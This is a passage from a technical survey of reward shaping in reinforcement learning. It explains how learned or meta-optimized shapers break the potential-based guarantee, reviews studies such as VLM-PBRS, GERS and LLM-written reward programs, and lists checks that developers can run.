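CenRA and ReLara give up the potential-based form, and ROSA's shaping rewards cancel only if the implementation follows the theory exactly. A learned shaper keeps the 1999 guarantee only if its shaping rewards still cancel while the potential, the stored data and sometimes the discount factor change. Each mistake described below leaves the sum of shaping rewards with a term that the agent's behaviour can influence.

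### Weighting the shaping reward instead of the potential

An outer level can break the potential-based form even when it starts from a valid potential. In the example with states A and B, γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the goal. The agent earns 0.9 for the step from A to B and loses 1 for either step from B. Suppose an outer level learns a weight on the shaping reward for each state, as BiPaRS does, and sets the weight to 1 at A and 0 at B. The agent still earns 0.9 for reaching B but no longer loses anything for leaving.

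| Behaviour from A | True return | With the potential | With weights 1 at A and 0 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 |
| Loop between A and B forever | 0 | 0 | 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74 |

Even with less extreme weights, looping gives a higher shaped return whenever the weight at A exceeds the weight at B by more than 0.19/0.81, or about 0.23. The outer gradient normally moves the weights away from such values, because looping lowers the true return, but noise or slow outer updates can leave them there while the policy trains.

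The remedy is to put the weight u(s) on the potential before taking the difference:

F = γu(s′)Φ(s′) − u(s)Φ(s)

This is ordinary shaping with the potential uΦ. Whatever the weights, the loop from A earns 0 and the direct route earns 0.9. A single weight for all states is also safe, as long as it stays constant during an episode, because it only rescales the potential. The drawback is that the outer level can now influence learning only in the ways a potential can.

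### A potential that changes during an episode

Suppose the program updates the potential while an episode is running, and let Φₜ be the potential in force when the agent arrives in state sₜ. Under the rule of Devlin and Kudenko, the shaping reward is

Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

This adds up to −Φ₀(s₀), as with a fixed potential. A program that keeps only the latest potential will probably use it for both terms and compute γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ). The discounted sum is then

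−Φ₀(s₀) − Σₜ γᵗ[Φₜ₊₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ)]

Each bracket is how much a state's potential changed while the agent was in it. The total depends on which states the agent visited, and therefore on its policy. If the potential of B is 1 when the agent arrives and 0 when it leaves, the agent keeps the 0.9, as in the weighted loop. The program can avoid this by computing each state's potential once, on arrival, and subtracting the stored value on the next step.

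With this rule, the potential never has to converge. Devlin and Kudenko tested it in a maze with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal, where the shortest route takes 41 steps. In one condition, each state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the Q-learning agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. Earlier work had assumed that an agent could not converge before its reward did.

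A similar leftover appears when the potential depends on something other than the state. In the framework of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model splits the task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one, so the potential is Φ(s, g) for state s and subgoal g. Their printed algorithm evaluates both terms of each step at the old subgoal. When the subgoal switches from g to g′ on arrival in sₜ, the sum keeps

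γᵗ[Φ(sₜ, g) − Φ(sₜ, g′)]

A finished subgoal should score close to the maximum and a new one close to zero, so the agent keeps nearly the full potential as a bonus for each subgoal it completes. In a separate test on 20 tasks, the language model's plans averaged 8 subgoals and the hand-written plans about 3.6. An agent would therefore earn a larger total bonus for following a plan padded with extra subgoals. Evaluating the arrival term at the new subgoal restores the cancellation. The error did not affect the paper's own training runs, which had shaping switched off to save computation.

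### Stored experience

Many learners, including deep Q-networks and SAC, keep past steps in a replay store and train on random samples from it. Evaluating the potential at the time of the visit makes the sum over one episode cancel, but these learners do not add up whole episodes. They connect steps from different times through their value estimates. If the step into a state carries an old potential and the step out of it carries a new one, each pass through the state leaves

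γ[Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s)]

Suppose the potential of B was 1 when the agent stored its steps from A to B, and an update reduced it to 0 before the agent stored its steps from B. The learner then trains on the rewards of the weighted loop, although every stored reward was correct when the program computed it. Q-learning averages the rewards of repeated steps, so if all the stored steps from B date from after the update, the agent learns to loop if more than about 23% of the stored steps from A to B date from before it.

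The program therefore has to store the task reward separately and compute the shaping reward for every sample with the same current potential. The adapting potential of Zou and colleagues works this way. A program can also recompute all the stored shaping rewards after each update to the potential.

This makes the data consistent, but the critic still has estimates from the old potential. Let D = Φ_new − Φ_old. A critic trained under the old potential estimates Q − Φ_old, and by Wiewiora's equivalence a shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one whose estimates are higher by Φ. After the switch, the unshaped equivalent is therefore

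(Q − Φ_old) + Φ_new = Q + D

Each revision of the potential thus shifts the agent's implied estimate of every state's value by D(s). The shift can be useful guidance if the agent knew little about the state, but if its estimate was already accurate, the shift is an error that it has to unlearn. Subtracting D(s) from the critic's output would remove the shift, but the new potential would then have no effect on learning. This suggests making large revisions early in training, when the agent knows little, and small ones later.

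### The state in which the episode stops

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed how the term γᴺΦ(s_N), left over when an episode stops in state s_N after N steps, can change the best policy.

In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. The shaped rewards are therefore 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the zero-reward state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over.

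The 1999 proof requires terminal states to have zero potential, and this requirement therefore has to apply to any state where an episode stops, even if the task could continue from there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The rule also covers potentials that change during training. Grześ gives an example with two agents, a game in which one final state is bad for both players. If that state keeps a large enough potential, steering towards it becomes a new equilibrium.

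Time limits are the most common case, because many training programs stop episodes after a fixed number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps in their grid experiments, so the leftover is γ³²⁴, or about 4%, of the last state's potential. They show that this can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most about 8% of the largest potential.

Whether to set the last potential to zero at a time limit depends on how the learner treats the limit. Some programs treat it as the end of the task. Others treat it as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of the last state's value to the return. A critic trained on shaped reward estimates V − Φ, where V is the value under the original reward and Φ is the potential, so the added value already includes the potential.

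| Potential of the last state | Limit as the end of the task | Limit as an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | none | −γᵀΦ(s_T) |
| Kept | γᵀΦ(s_T) | none |

A program that always sets the last potential to zero and also adds the critic's estimate has the same error as one that does neither, but with the opposite sign.

### A discount factor that does not match

Suppose the shaping reward uses a discount factor γ_F while the learner discounts with γ. In a task that never ends, the sum is

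−Φ(s₀) + (γ_F − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The mismatch between γ_F and γ acts as a direct reward of (γ_F − γ)Φ(s) for every visit to a state. In the A–B example with γ_F = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent gains Φ(B) by stepping from A to B and loses the same amount when it steps back, but the loss is discounted by one more step. Each loop therefore adds to the return. With Φ(B) = 1, the gain is too small to make looping better than going to the goal, but once Φ(B) is above about 2.1, looping gives the higher return.

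Grześ explains why the discount factors must match by treating the agent's choice of policy as a choice of visit counts. Let λ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The discounted visits to s must equal μ(s), the probability of starting there, plus γ times the discounted visits that flow into s. Substituting this into the total shaping reward cancels all the counts and leaves −Σμ(s)Φ(s), which no policy can change. If the shaping reward uses any factor other than γ, the counts stay in the formula and the total depends on the policy.

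Learning the discount, as BARFI does, can make the learner's discount differ from the one in the shaping reward during training. If the learner's discount fell from 0.99 to 0.9 while the shaping reward kept 0.99, every visit to a state s would earn an extra 0.09Φ(s). Recomputing the shaping reward with the new discount restores the potential-based form, but the theorem then guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies for a discount of 0.9, not those for 0.99.

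### Potentials that depend on the action

When the potential encodes advice about actions, such as that the step from B to the goal is good, it takes the form Φ(s, a), and the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. This lowers the value of the action that the advice recommends, as in Gupta and colleagues' cart-pole tests. If the advice gives the step from B to the goal a potential of 1 and every other action 0, the shaped value of that step is 1 − 1 = 0. The step back to A still has a value of 0.81, so an agent that picks the action with the higher value goes back to A.

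The agent can correct this by adding the potential back when it chooses actions, comparing Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). The values are then 1 and 0.81 again. A Q-learner has to use the same rule to pick the next action a′ in its updates. If the potential is still being learned, the Q-learner has to use the current version throughout.

In REINFORCE, the correction removes the effect of the advice, because the shaped return from step t is Gₜ − Φ(sₜ, aₜ) and adding the potential back gives exactly the unshaped return Gₜ. An algorithm that learns a policy directly can use the advice only if the potential enters some other way, for example as a starting preference for the recommended actions.

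### Clipping and normalizing

Training programs often clip rewards to a fixed range or rescale them to keep the updates at a manageable size. If a program does this to r + F, the shaping terms may no longer cancel. For example, if Φ(B) is 3 and the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, clipping can change the rewards for entering and leaving B by different amounts.

| Step | Shaped reward | After clipping |
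|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2.7 | 1 |
| B to goal | 1 − 3 = −2 | −1 |
| B to A | −3 | −1 |

The direct route from A is now worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Each loop also earns 0.1, and looping forever is worth 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, so the agent does better if it never reaches the goal. Clipping has removed both the task reward and the difference between what the agent gains at B and what it loses by leaving.

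Dividing all rewards by one fixed positive number does no harm. Many programs, however, divide by a running estimate σₜ of the reward's scale, which changes as training goes on. The sum then contains the extra term

Σₜ γᵗΦ(sₜ)(1/σₜ₋₁ − 1/σₜ), for t from 1 onwards

This term is small once the estimate has settled, but it can be large early in training, when designers most want shaping to help. Subtracting the average reward also shifts the reward at every step by the same amount, so in tasks that end, the agent gains or loses by finishing sooner. Khabibullaev and Dandekar normalized rewards by their scale, so they describe the cancellation between shaping and critic as only approximate in their experiments.

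Applying a squashing function to the potential before taking the difference preserves the potential-based form, since the squashed function is also a potential. A designer who wants small shaping rewards can therefore bound Φ instead of F.

### Testing a learned shaper

For a free-form shaper, or for a program whose details are uncertain, a designer can check the rewards themselves. If F is potential-based, the discounted shaping sum along any path of n steps from state x to state y is

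γⁿΦ(y) − Φ(x)

Two paths of the same length between the same two states must therefore have the same sum, but paths of different lengths can have different sums even if the shaper is sound. In the A–B example with the valid potential, going from A to B directly gives a sum of 0.9, while going from A to B, back to A and to B again gives 0.9³ = 0.73. Complete episodes are the simplest to compare, because the potential of the final state is zero and the sum must be −Φ(x) whatever the length. With the weights of 1 and 0, the shaping sum from A to the goal is 0.9 by the direct route and 1.63 with one loop first, so the shaper fails this test.

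Loops provide another check. If the shaping is potential-based, the discounted shaping rewards over an n-step loop from x back to x must sum to −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(x), so dividing the sum by −(1 − γⁿ) gives an estimate of Φ(x). All loops through x and all complete episodes from x must give the same estimate. In the weighted example, the loop from A gives −4.74 and the direct route gives −0.9, so this check fails.

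When there are many states, the designer can instead train a network Φ to make γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as close as possible to F on stored steps, with Φ set to zero in terminal states. The remaining error measures how far the shaper is from the potential-based form. If the error is at most ε on every step, the best policy under the shaped reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return. In the weighted example, even the best fit leaves an error of about 0.39 on some step, so at γ = 0.9 the bound is about 7.8, far more than the return available in the whole task.

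The test should use the rewards the learner receives after clipping and normalizing, with the task reward subtracted. It covers only the steps in the data, so it can miss a loop that the agent hasn't found yet. If the test fails, the 1999 theorem no longer applies, but the optimal policy may still be unchanged.

### A potential from a vision-language model

A 2026 system shows that a program can revise a potential throughout training and still meet most of these requirements. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn the potential from the judgements of a vision-language model, a model that takes images and text as input. Their method, VLM-PBRS, works as follows:

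1. An agent explores without shaping and stores images of the states it visits.
2. The program picks random pairs of images and asks the vision-language model in which of the two a goal such as "Open a drawer" is closer to being achieved.
3. A second network learns to give each image a score, so that the preferred image of a pair tends to score higher.
4. The potential is 0.9 times the score after a squashing function that limits it to between 0 and 1.
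5. The program recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored steps, and the agent trains on them with SAC.

Every 4,000 steps, the program collects 20 new judgements and updates the potential, so a run of a million steps needs about 5,000 judgements. The program fits the potential to the model's answers, not to how well the agent learns, so the vanishing meta-gradient does not affect this update.

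| Requirement | VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|
| One potential for all stored steps | met, by recomputing the store after each update |
| Same potential on arriving and leaving | met for the same reason, even when an update falls in mid-episode |
| Zero potential at the end | stated for terminal states, but episodes end only at a time limit |
| Matching discount factors | met, with a fixed factor of 0.99 |
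| Correction for action-dependent potentials | not needed, since the score depends only on the image |
| No clipping of the summed reward | met as described, since the squashing applies to Φ |

The only open question is whether SAC treats the time limit as the end of the task, which Müller and Kudenko do not specify. If it does, the leftover is at most 0.006 in the tasks with 500-step episodes and 0.054 in those with 280-step episodes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position, so even a single successful step at the end of a 280-step episode is worth 0.061 after discounting. The leftover is therefore too small to make failing look better than succeeding.

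Müller and Kudenko tested the method with a simulated robot arm on four tasks from Meta-World and three from Franka Kitchen, a cluttered kitchen scene. They compared it with SAC on the task reward alone, SAC with a hand-designed dense reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the task reward to RL-VLM-F. They ran each method five times per task. They also measured how often the model's judgements were right; always choosing the same position in the pair would be right 49.5% of the time.

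| Task | Correct judgements | Result with VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | faster than the task reward alone and the hand-designed reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | faster than the task reward alone |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | slightly better than the task reward alone |
| Open a door | 48.5% | slightly better than the task reward alone |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | faster than the task reward alone |
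| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | faster than the task reward alone |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | faster than the task reward alone |

RL-VLM-F did about as well on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. Both methods learn from the model's judgements, so this comparison is the best evidence for the potential-based form. Errors in the judgements slowed the potential-based method but misled RL-VLM-F. The comparison with the task reward alone is less controlled, because those agents had a replay buffer five times as large. The accuracy of the judgements also does not predict the gain across tasks. Button-pressing had one of the less accurate sets of judgements and the most impressive result, while learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable despite better judgements.

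In another test on the door task, with 20 runs per setting, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Judgements that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. When fewer than 50% were right, agents tended to start out worse than without shaping, but they still learned the task, even when every judgement was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a misleading potential may still help by making the agent explore more.

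The remaining problem they name is that the shaping rewards keep changing, which may hinder convergence. Recomputing the stored shaping rewards cannot solve this, because the critic's estimates still come from the earlier potential. The limit on the potential keeps the disturbance small, since an update can shift the implied value of a state by at most 0.9. By comparison, an agent that gets the object into position after 50 steps of a kitchen episode and keeps it there earns a discounted return of about 54. The updates can therefore outweigh the agent's own value estimates before its first success, when those estimates are close to zero, but hardly affect them afterwards.

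## How an optimized shaper comes to change the objective

VLM-PBRS could tolerate wrong judgements because its shaping reward is potential-based. A free-form shaper lacks this protection, so when the policy trains on r + F, only the outer score ties the agent to the task. Gupta and colleagues argue that their outer level can safeguard against a misleading auxiliary reward. But it corrects such a reward only if doing so improves the outer score, and that score can stay high while the shaping reward is wrong.

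### Where the outer score misleads

Many outer levels measure the effect of only a few policy updates, so they favour behaviour that raises the return soonest. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5, or attempt a skill that gives 1 when it succeeds. The agent succeeds 10% of the time at first and improves only with practice. Taking the safe action more often gives a higher true return, so a one-step meta-gradient raises the shaping reward for that action until the success rate reaches 50%. If the bonus exceeds 0.5 before then, the safe action gives more shaped reward than the skill would even if the agent mastered it. The agent then hardly practises, and its success rate may take very long to reach 50%, where the outer gradient would reverse. An unshaped agent also prefers the safe action at first, but it switches to the skill as soon as its success rate passes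 50%. An outer score taken after a long training run would favour a bonus for practising the skill.

The score also depends on the environments used to compute it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that a designer has particular training situations in mind, and that a reward that works in those may produce unwanted behaviour in new ones. They therefore treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a full statement of it.

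Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often this happens when people choose the reward. In their survey of 24 reinforcement-learning experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which amounts to running the outer level by hand. They then gave 30 experts an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

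The rewards had to work wherever the food and water were. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the experts' rewards had an optimal policy that solved the task, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay in that state and never eat. Each training run used one random placement out of 12, so an expert who trained only a few agents could easily miss the hard placements.

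Picking the environments that look hardest isn't enough either. In tests on automated driving, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) found that some environments rated easy were among the most useful for finding flaws in a reward. In one of them, the car crashed on a rather empty road with two other vehicles.

An outer score is also an estimate, and an optimizer that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. If 60 shaping rewards are equally good and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the top score is about 2.3 standard errors above the real value on average. Running more episodes per candidate reduces this error but doesn't help if the task reward omits something the designer cares about.

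Ties on the inner level cause a different problem. They can leave the outer score without a definite value, because the measured score then depends on where the learner started. Suppose an agent makes a single decision, with a task reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and a shaping reward of 1 for B. Both actions now earn 1, so the policy gradient is zero and the agent keeps its starting policy. A learner that starts by choosing A 95% of the time has a true return of 0.95, which looks fine, but one that starts at 50% stays at 0.5 and one that starts at 5% stays at 0.05. A meta-gradient would lower the bonus for B, but it is about 28 times smaller at 95% than at 50%. Scoring each shaping reward on several learners with different starting policies would reveal the tie.

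### A reward that fits one learner

Developers may also reuse a shaping reward under conditions in which the outer level never scored it. Hu and colleagues successfully trained new policies with their learned weights, but on the same task and with the same algorithm. BARFI's learned reward may correct for a discount that one policy-gradient program omits, in which case a program that already applies the discount would apply it twice. Even a longer run can cause trouble if the shaped reward contains a loop like the one between A and B with weights of 1 and 0, which is harmless until the agent finds it. A shaper trained on mazes whose exit is always on the right may learn to reward steps to the right, which is useless when the exit is on the left.

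Booth and colleagues tested the first kind of reuse. They trained Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 combinations of the four rewards in the food-and-water task, ten times per setting, with different discount factors and learning rates. They then ranked the rewards by the true score the agents collected during training and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.11 between two learning rates. How well a reward worked in one setting was therefore almost no help in predicting how well it would work in another.

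For neural-network learners, Booth and colleagues used 107 rewards that the experts had tried. The highest agreement was between PPO and A2C, with a tau of 0.25. DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, had a tau of about zero with each of the others. One reward led to a total score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 runs, the 90% intervals were about 95,000 to 183,000 for DDQN and −29,000 to 59,000 for A2C. The difference is real, but the gap between the centres of the intervals, about 139,000 and 15,000, is much smaller than the original gap. The original gap was partly luck, as can happen when picking the best of 60 candidates.

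The low correlations may overstate the problem somewhat, because they are computed over thousands of rewards and also depend on the order among those that hardly work at all, which is mostly noise. The experts' own choices are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if another reward the same person had tried did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 experts had overfitted. One of them tried a reward that reached 138,092 with DDQN and then submitted another that reached 1,031.

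If a developer tunes a shaping reward with one learning algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with a second, the first has an unfair advantage. Booth and colleagues suggest optimizing the reward together with the other design choices instead of fixing it first. That would find better combinations, but the resulting reward would fit its learner even more closely.

### Changing the objective on purpose

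A reward fitted to one learner can be justified, because a reward both defines what the designer wants and guides the agent's learning or planning. An agent with unlimited time and computation can use the same reward for both roles, but a limited agent may need a different one for guidance. Singh, Lewis and Barto made this argument in 2009, Sorg later developed it with Singh and Lewis, and LIRPG builds on it.

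Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, write this as the optimal reward problem:

R* = the reward R that maximizes E[ true return | agent G trained or planning with R in environment M ]

The optimal reward problem is the two-level problem with the agent G on the inner level, except that G need not reach an optimum and R can be any function of s, a and s′. Bahrpeyma separates shaping, which adds to the task reward, from methods that replace it, and the optimal reward problem allows both. The optimal reward also depends on G by definition.

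In a version of the food-and-water task that never ends, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best reward for their learner was −0.05 when hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when only hungry, 1 when only thirsty and 0.5 when neither. The true score depends only on hunger, yet this reward gives a hungry agent slightly more when it is not thirsty. In the version that Booth and colleagues used, the best reward for Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 was the same for a hungry agent whether or not it was thirsty, and for PPO and A2C the best of the 107 rewards was the true score. Only some learners seem to need an extra reward for drinking.

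### Would a potential have been enough?

Sorg and colleagues studied agents that plan at every step by using a model of the environment to look H steps ahead, ignoring everything after that. Chess and other game programs have long compensated for this limit by adding a heuristic value L(s) at the last state of each simulated path. Sorg and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to shaping with L as the potential. Over H steps, the intermediate shaping terms cancel, leaving the discounted heuristic value of the last state minus a term that is the same for every path and so doesn't affect the choice of action.

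Whether a potential is enough therefore depends on where the agent's errors come from. If the agent calculates every possible outcome up to step H and its only limitation is the cut-off, then L = V* corrects the error exactly, and no other reward can do better.

Most planners also make errors inside the H steps. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a route with a sure reward of 0.4 and a corridor where it must pick one of two gambles. Each gamble gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the corridor's expected return is 0. A planner that samples each gamble once and takes the better result gets an estimate of 1 three times out of four. It then enters the corridor, and its average true return is 0.1. No potential can change the comparison, because both routes end the episode after two steps in terminal states with zero potential. But a penalty of 0.7 for entering the corridor lowers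 the estimate of 1 to 0.3, so the planner always takes the sure 0.4.

The penalty works because it depends on the path, while potential-based rewards add up to an amount that doesn't. Sorg and colleagues use this difference to prove that potential-based rewards are a strict subset of all rewards.

They tested the difference in random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start, and falling into a pit returns it to the start with no reward. In the first experiment, each move went astray with probability 0.2, and the planner, Sparse Sampling, drew only two possible next states for each action. A gradient method adjusted either a general reward, with a separate number for every transition, or a potential, with one number for every state. Because the planned values directly determine the agent's actions, the method could differentiate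 the action probabilities with respect to the reward without passing through any learning update.

Over 100 mazes per condition, the learned general rewards outperformed the learned potentials at every planning depth and brought the agents close to optimal behaviour. With V* as the potential, a planner that looked one step ahead did better than one that looked three steps ahead, because the deeper search accumulated more sampling errors, which V* doesn't correct.

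The second experiment used UCT, a planner that simulates complete paths and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. Its early simulations include many bad actions, which distort its estimates. The mazes were deterministic, so sampling noise did not add to this distortion. With 100 simulated paths per decision, general rewards again did better than potentials, especially when the planner looked far ahead. At a depth of five steps, a learned potential also did better than V*, so V* was again not the best potential for a limited agent.

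Potentials would therefore not have been enough for the planners that people use in practice. However, Sorg and colleagues tuned the reward for one planner in one small maze at a time, and a reward that compensates for a planner's weakness distorts the objective for a planner without that weakness. If a better planner used the reward with the corridor penalty in a new maze where the corridor was really worth 0.6, the agent would value the corridor at −0.1 and take the route worth 0.4.

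### Shaping for a validation score

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* changes the objective to help the agent cope with environments it hasn't trained in, rather than to raise the training return. The method, GERS, adds to the task reward a weighted sum of the state variables and the action, each scaled to a comparable range. The weights lie between −5 and 5 and apply on every step. The total added over an episode depends on the path the agent takes, so the term is not potential-based.

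The experiments use four simulated robots. The agent trains in one environment with standard physics. The 25 validation environments and 100 test environments multiply two physical quantities, such as the robot's torso mass and the floor friction, by factors between 0.1 and 3. The validation environments return only a score, and the search never uses the test environments.

The first PPO agent, which is also the baseline, trains for 30 million steps on the task reward. The search then runs for up to 100 rounds, with 60 sets of weights in each. For every set, a copy of the current agent trains for 81,920 steps, then plays four episodes in each validation environment. The best copy becomes the current agent for the next round.

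A full search takes about 490 million training steps, of which the surviving line of agents trains for only about 8 million. A comparison method, domain randomization, trains directly on the standard environment and all 25 validation environments. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true return in the test environments over five runs.

| Task | PPO, one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
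|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS has a higher average than PPO on all four tasks, but none of the differences is statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. The study attributes this to the small number of runs. With five runs per method, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/252, or 0.0079, so no difference of any size could have been significant. InvertedPendulum and Hopper both have this minimum p-value, and the improvement on those two tasks is probably real. On Ant, the improvement is small compared with the spread between runs.

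It is less clear that the shaping reward caused the improvement. Keeping the best of 60 agents in every round could by itself produce agents that generalize better, even if all 60 trained on the unchanged task reward. The study acknowledges this gap and proposes a search with the reward held fixed, but did not run one.

The search over weights also didn't converge. The study attributes this to the short inner runs, which meant that the shaping rewards were ranked by the scores of half-trained agents. Longer runs would give a better ranking but might let the agents overfit to the training environment again. The agents still did well on most tasks when one of the two physical quantities went beyond the range used in validation (up to 4.5 times its normal value), but their returns dropped sharply when both did.

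### Rewards that a language model writes

A language model can also replace the outer level. It reads a task description and writes the shaping reward as a short program, which it may revise after a trial run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong. The programs it studies do not follow the potential-based form, so policy invariance is not guaranteed.

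The most damaging error, called reward flooding, is giving a small reward on every step that adds up to more than the reward for completing the task. In a grid task where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one program gave 0.02 for each forward step. The agent walked in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, 0.02 on every step adds up to a discounted total of 2, twice the reward of 1 for finishing immediately. The other frequent error is misreading the environment's interface, such as by using the wrong number for an action. Rewards too small to have any effect were rarer.

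Wang and colleagues try to catch these errors automatically. After a trial run of 500 episodes, their program checks the average shaped reward and the success rate. A reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests flooding, and values below 0.1 for both suggest that the shaping is too weak. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives the result and rewrites the reward, up to three times. A new PPO agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes. The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes, with ten runs per condition.

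| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping clearly helps on the first two tasks. More training doesn't explain the gain on the key task, since unshaped agents with 4,500 episodes still succeeded only 4.7% of the time. On the last two tasks, the agents did better without shaping, so a designer who looked only at the first two would wrongly conclude that the procedure is safe.

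The automatic diagnosis also contributes less than the table suggests. Much of the gain comes from a general list of common mistakes in the prompt. Success on KeyCorridor was 70.7% when the language model got this list and the scores but no diagnosis, and 11.5% when it got only the scores. Wang and colleagues then added the same list and a full description of the interface to one-attempt prompts, and compared the results with those of the revised versions for three language models on two tasks. Revision didn't help significantly in any of the six cases. For Haiku on KeyCorridor, success fell from 52.1% to 46.5%.

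The warnings can make a good reward worse. Two simulated running-robot tasks have no finish, so the environment never reports a success, while the average reward on one of them is in the thousands. The check therefore reported flooding after every trial, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, the resulting agents averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for unshaped agents given the same number of episodes. In a small test on KeyCorridor with three runs per condition, switching off the flooding check raised the success rate from 71% to 100%.

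Short trials were another source of error. Final success on KeyCorridor was 49% with trial runs of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. Three runs per trial length are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with the failure of the short-horizon outer score, since a useful reward may show little effect after 300 episodes.

### Checks that a developer can run

The simplest check is to record the task reward separately and score every agent on it alone. If the shaped return rises while the task return stays flat, shaping may have changed the objective. The test should use new environments and new training runs, because the outer level selected the shaping reward for its results on the old ones. It should also include an unshaped agent with the same training budget. This comparison showed that shaping did not help on Hopper. If the outer level kept the best of many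 agents, the control should keep the best of equally many agents trained on the task reward. The test also needs enough runs, because the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With six runs per method, the lowest p-value possible in the GERS study's test was 2/924, or 0.0022.

A second check is to remove the shaping reward and continue training. If the true return then rises, the shaping reward was probably holding the agent at a different optimum. If the return doesn't rise, the shaping reward may still have been at fault. For example, an agent that learned to walk in circles and never finds the goal gets no task reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Even with a clear reward signal, recovery can be slow. An agent that takes the better of two actions 1% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a step size of 1, needs more than 100 exact policy-gradient updates to return to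 50%. The developer should therefore also start a run from a policy known to be good and see whether training on the shaped reward makes it worse.

The critic complicates this check because it has learned to predict shaped returns. Once the shaping stops, its errors can temporarily damage a good policy. Freezing the policy until the critic has been retrained on the task reward avoids this.

The third check is to train a different learner from scratch on the finished shaping reward, with another algorithm, another discount factor or a longer run. If it fails, comparing shaped returns helps the developer find out why. If the failed agent collects more shaped reward than a good policy does, the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, as the bonus for forward steps did. If it collects less, the reward may be sound and the learner may not have optimized it. In tasks with few states, value iteration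 can compute the optimal policy directly, so the check doesn't depend on a learner. Booth and colleagues used it to decide which of the experts' rewards were valid.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure that needs no further training and compares how a person and the reward rank different sets of behaviour. For a shaping reward, the developer could replace the person's ranking with one based on the true return. A potential-based reward would then match that ranking completely for behaviour that starts in the same state and runs to the end of the episode. Unlike the other checks, a person's ranking can also catch faults in the task reward itself, but the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from what they really want.
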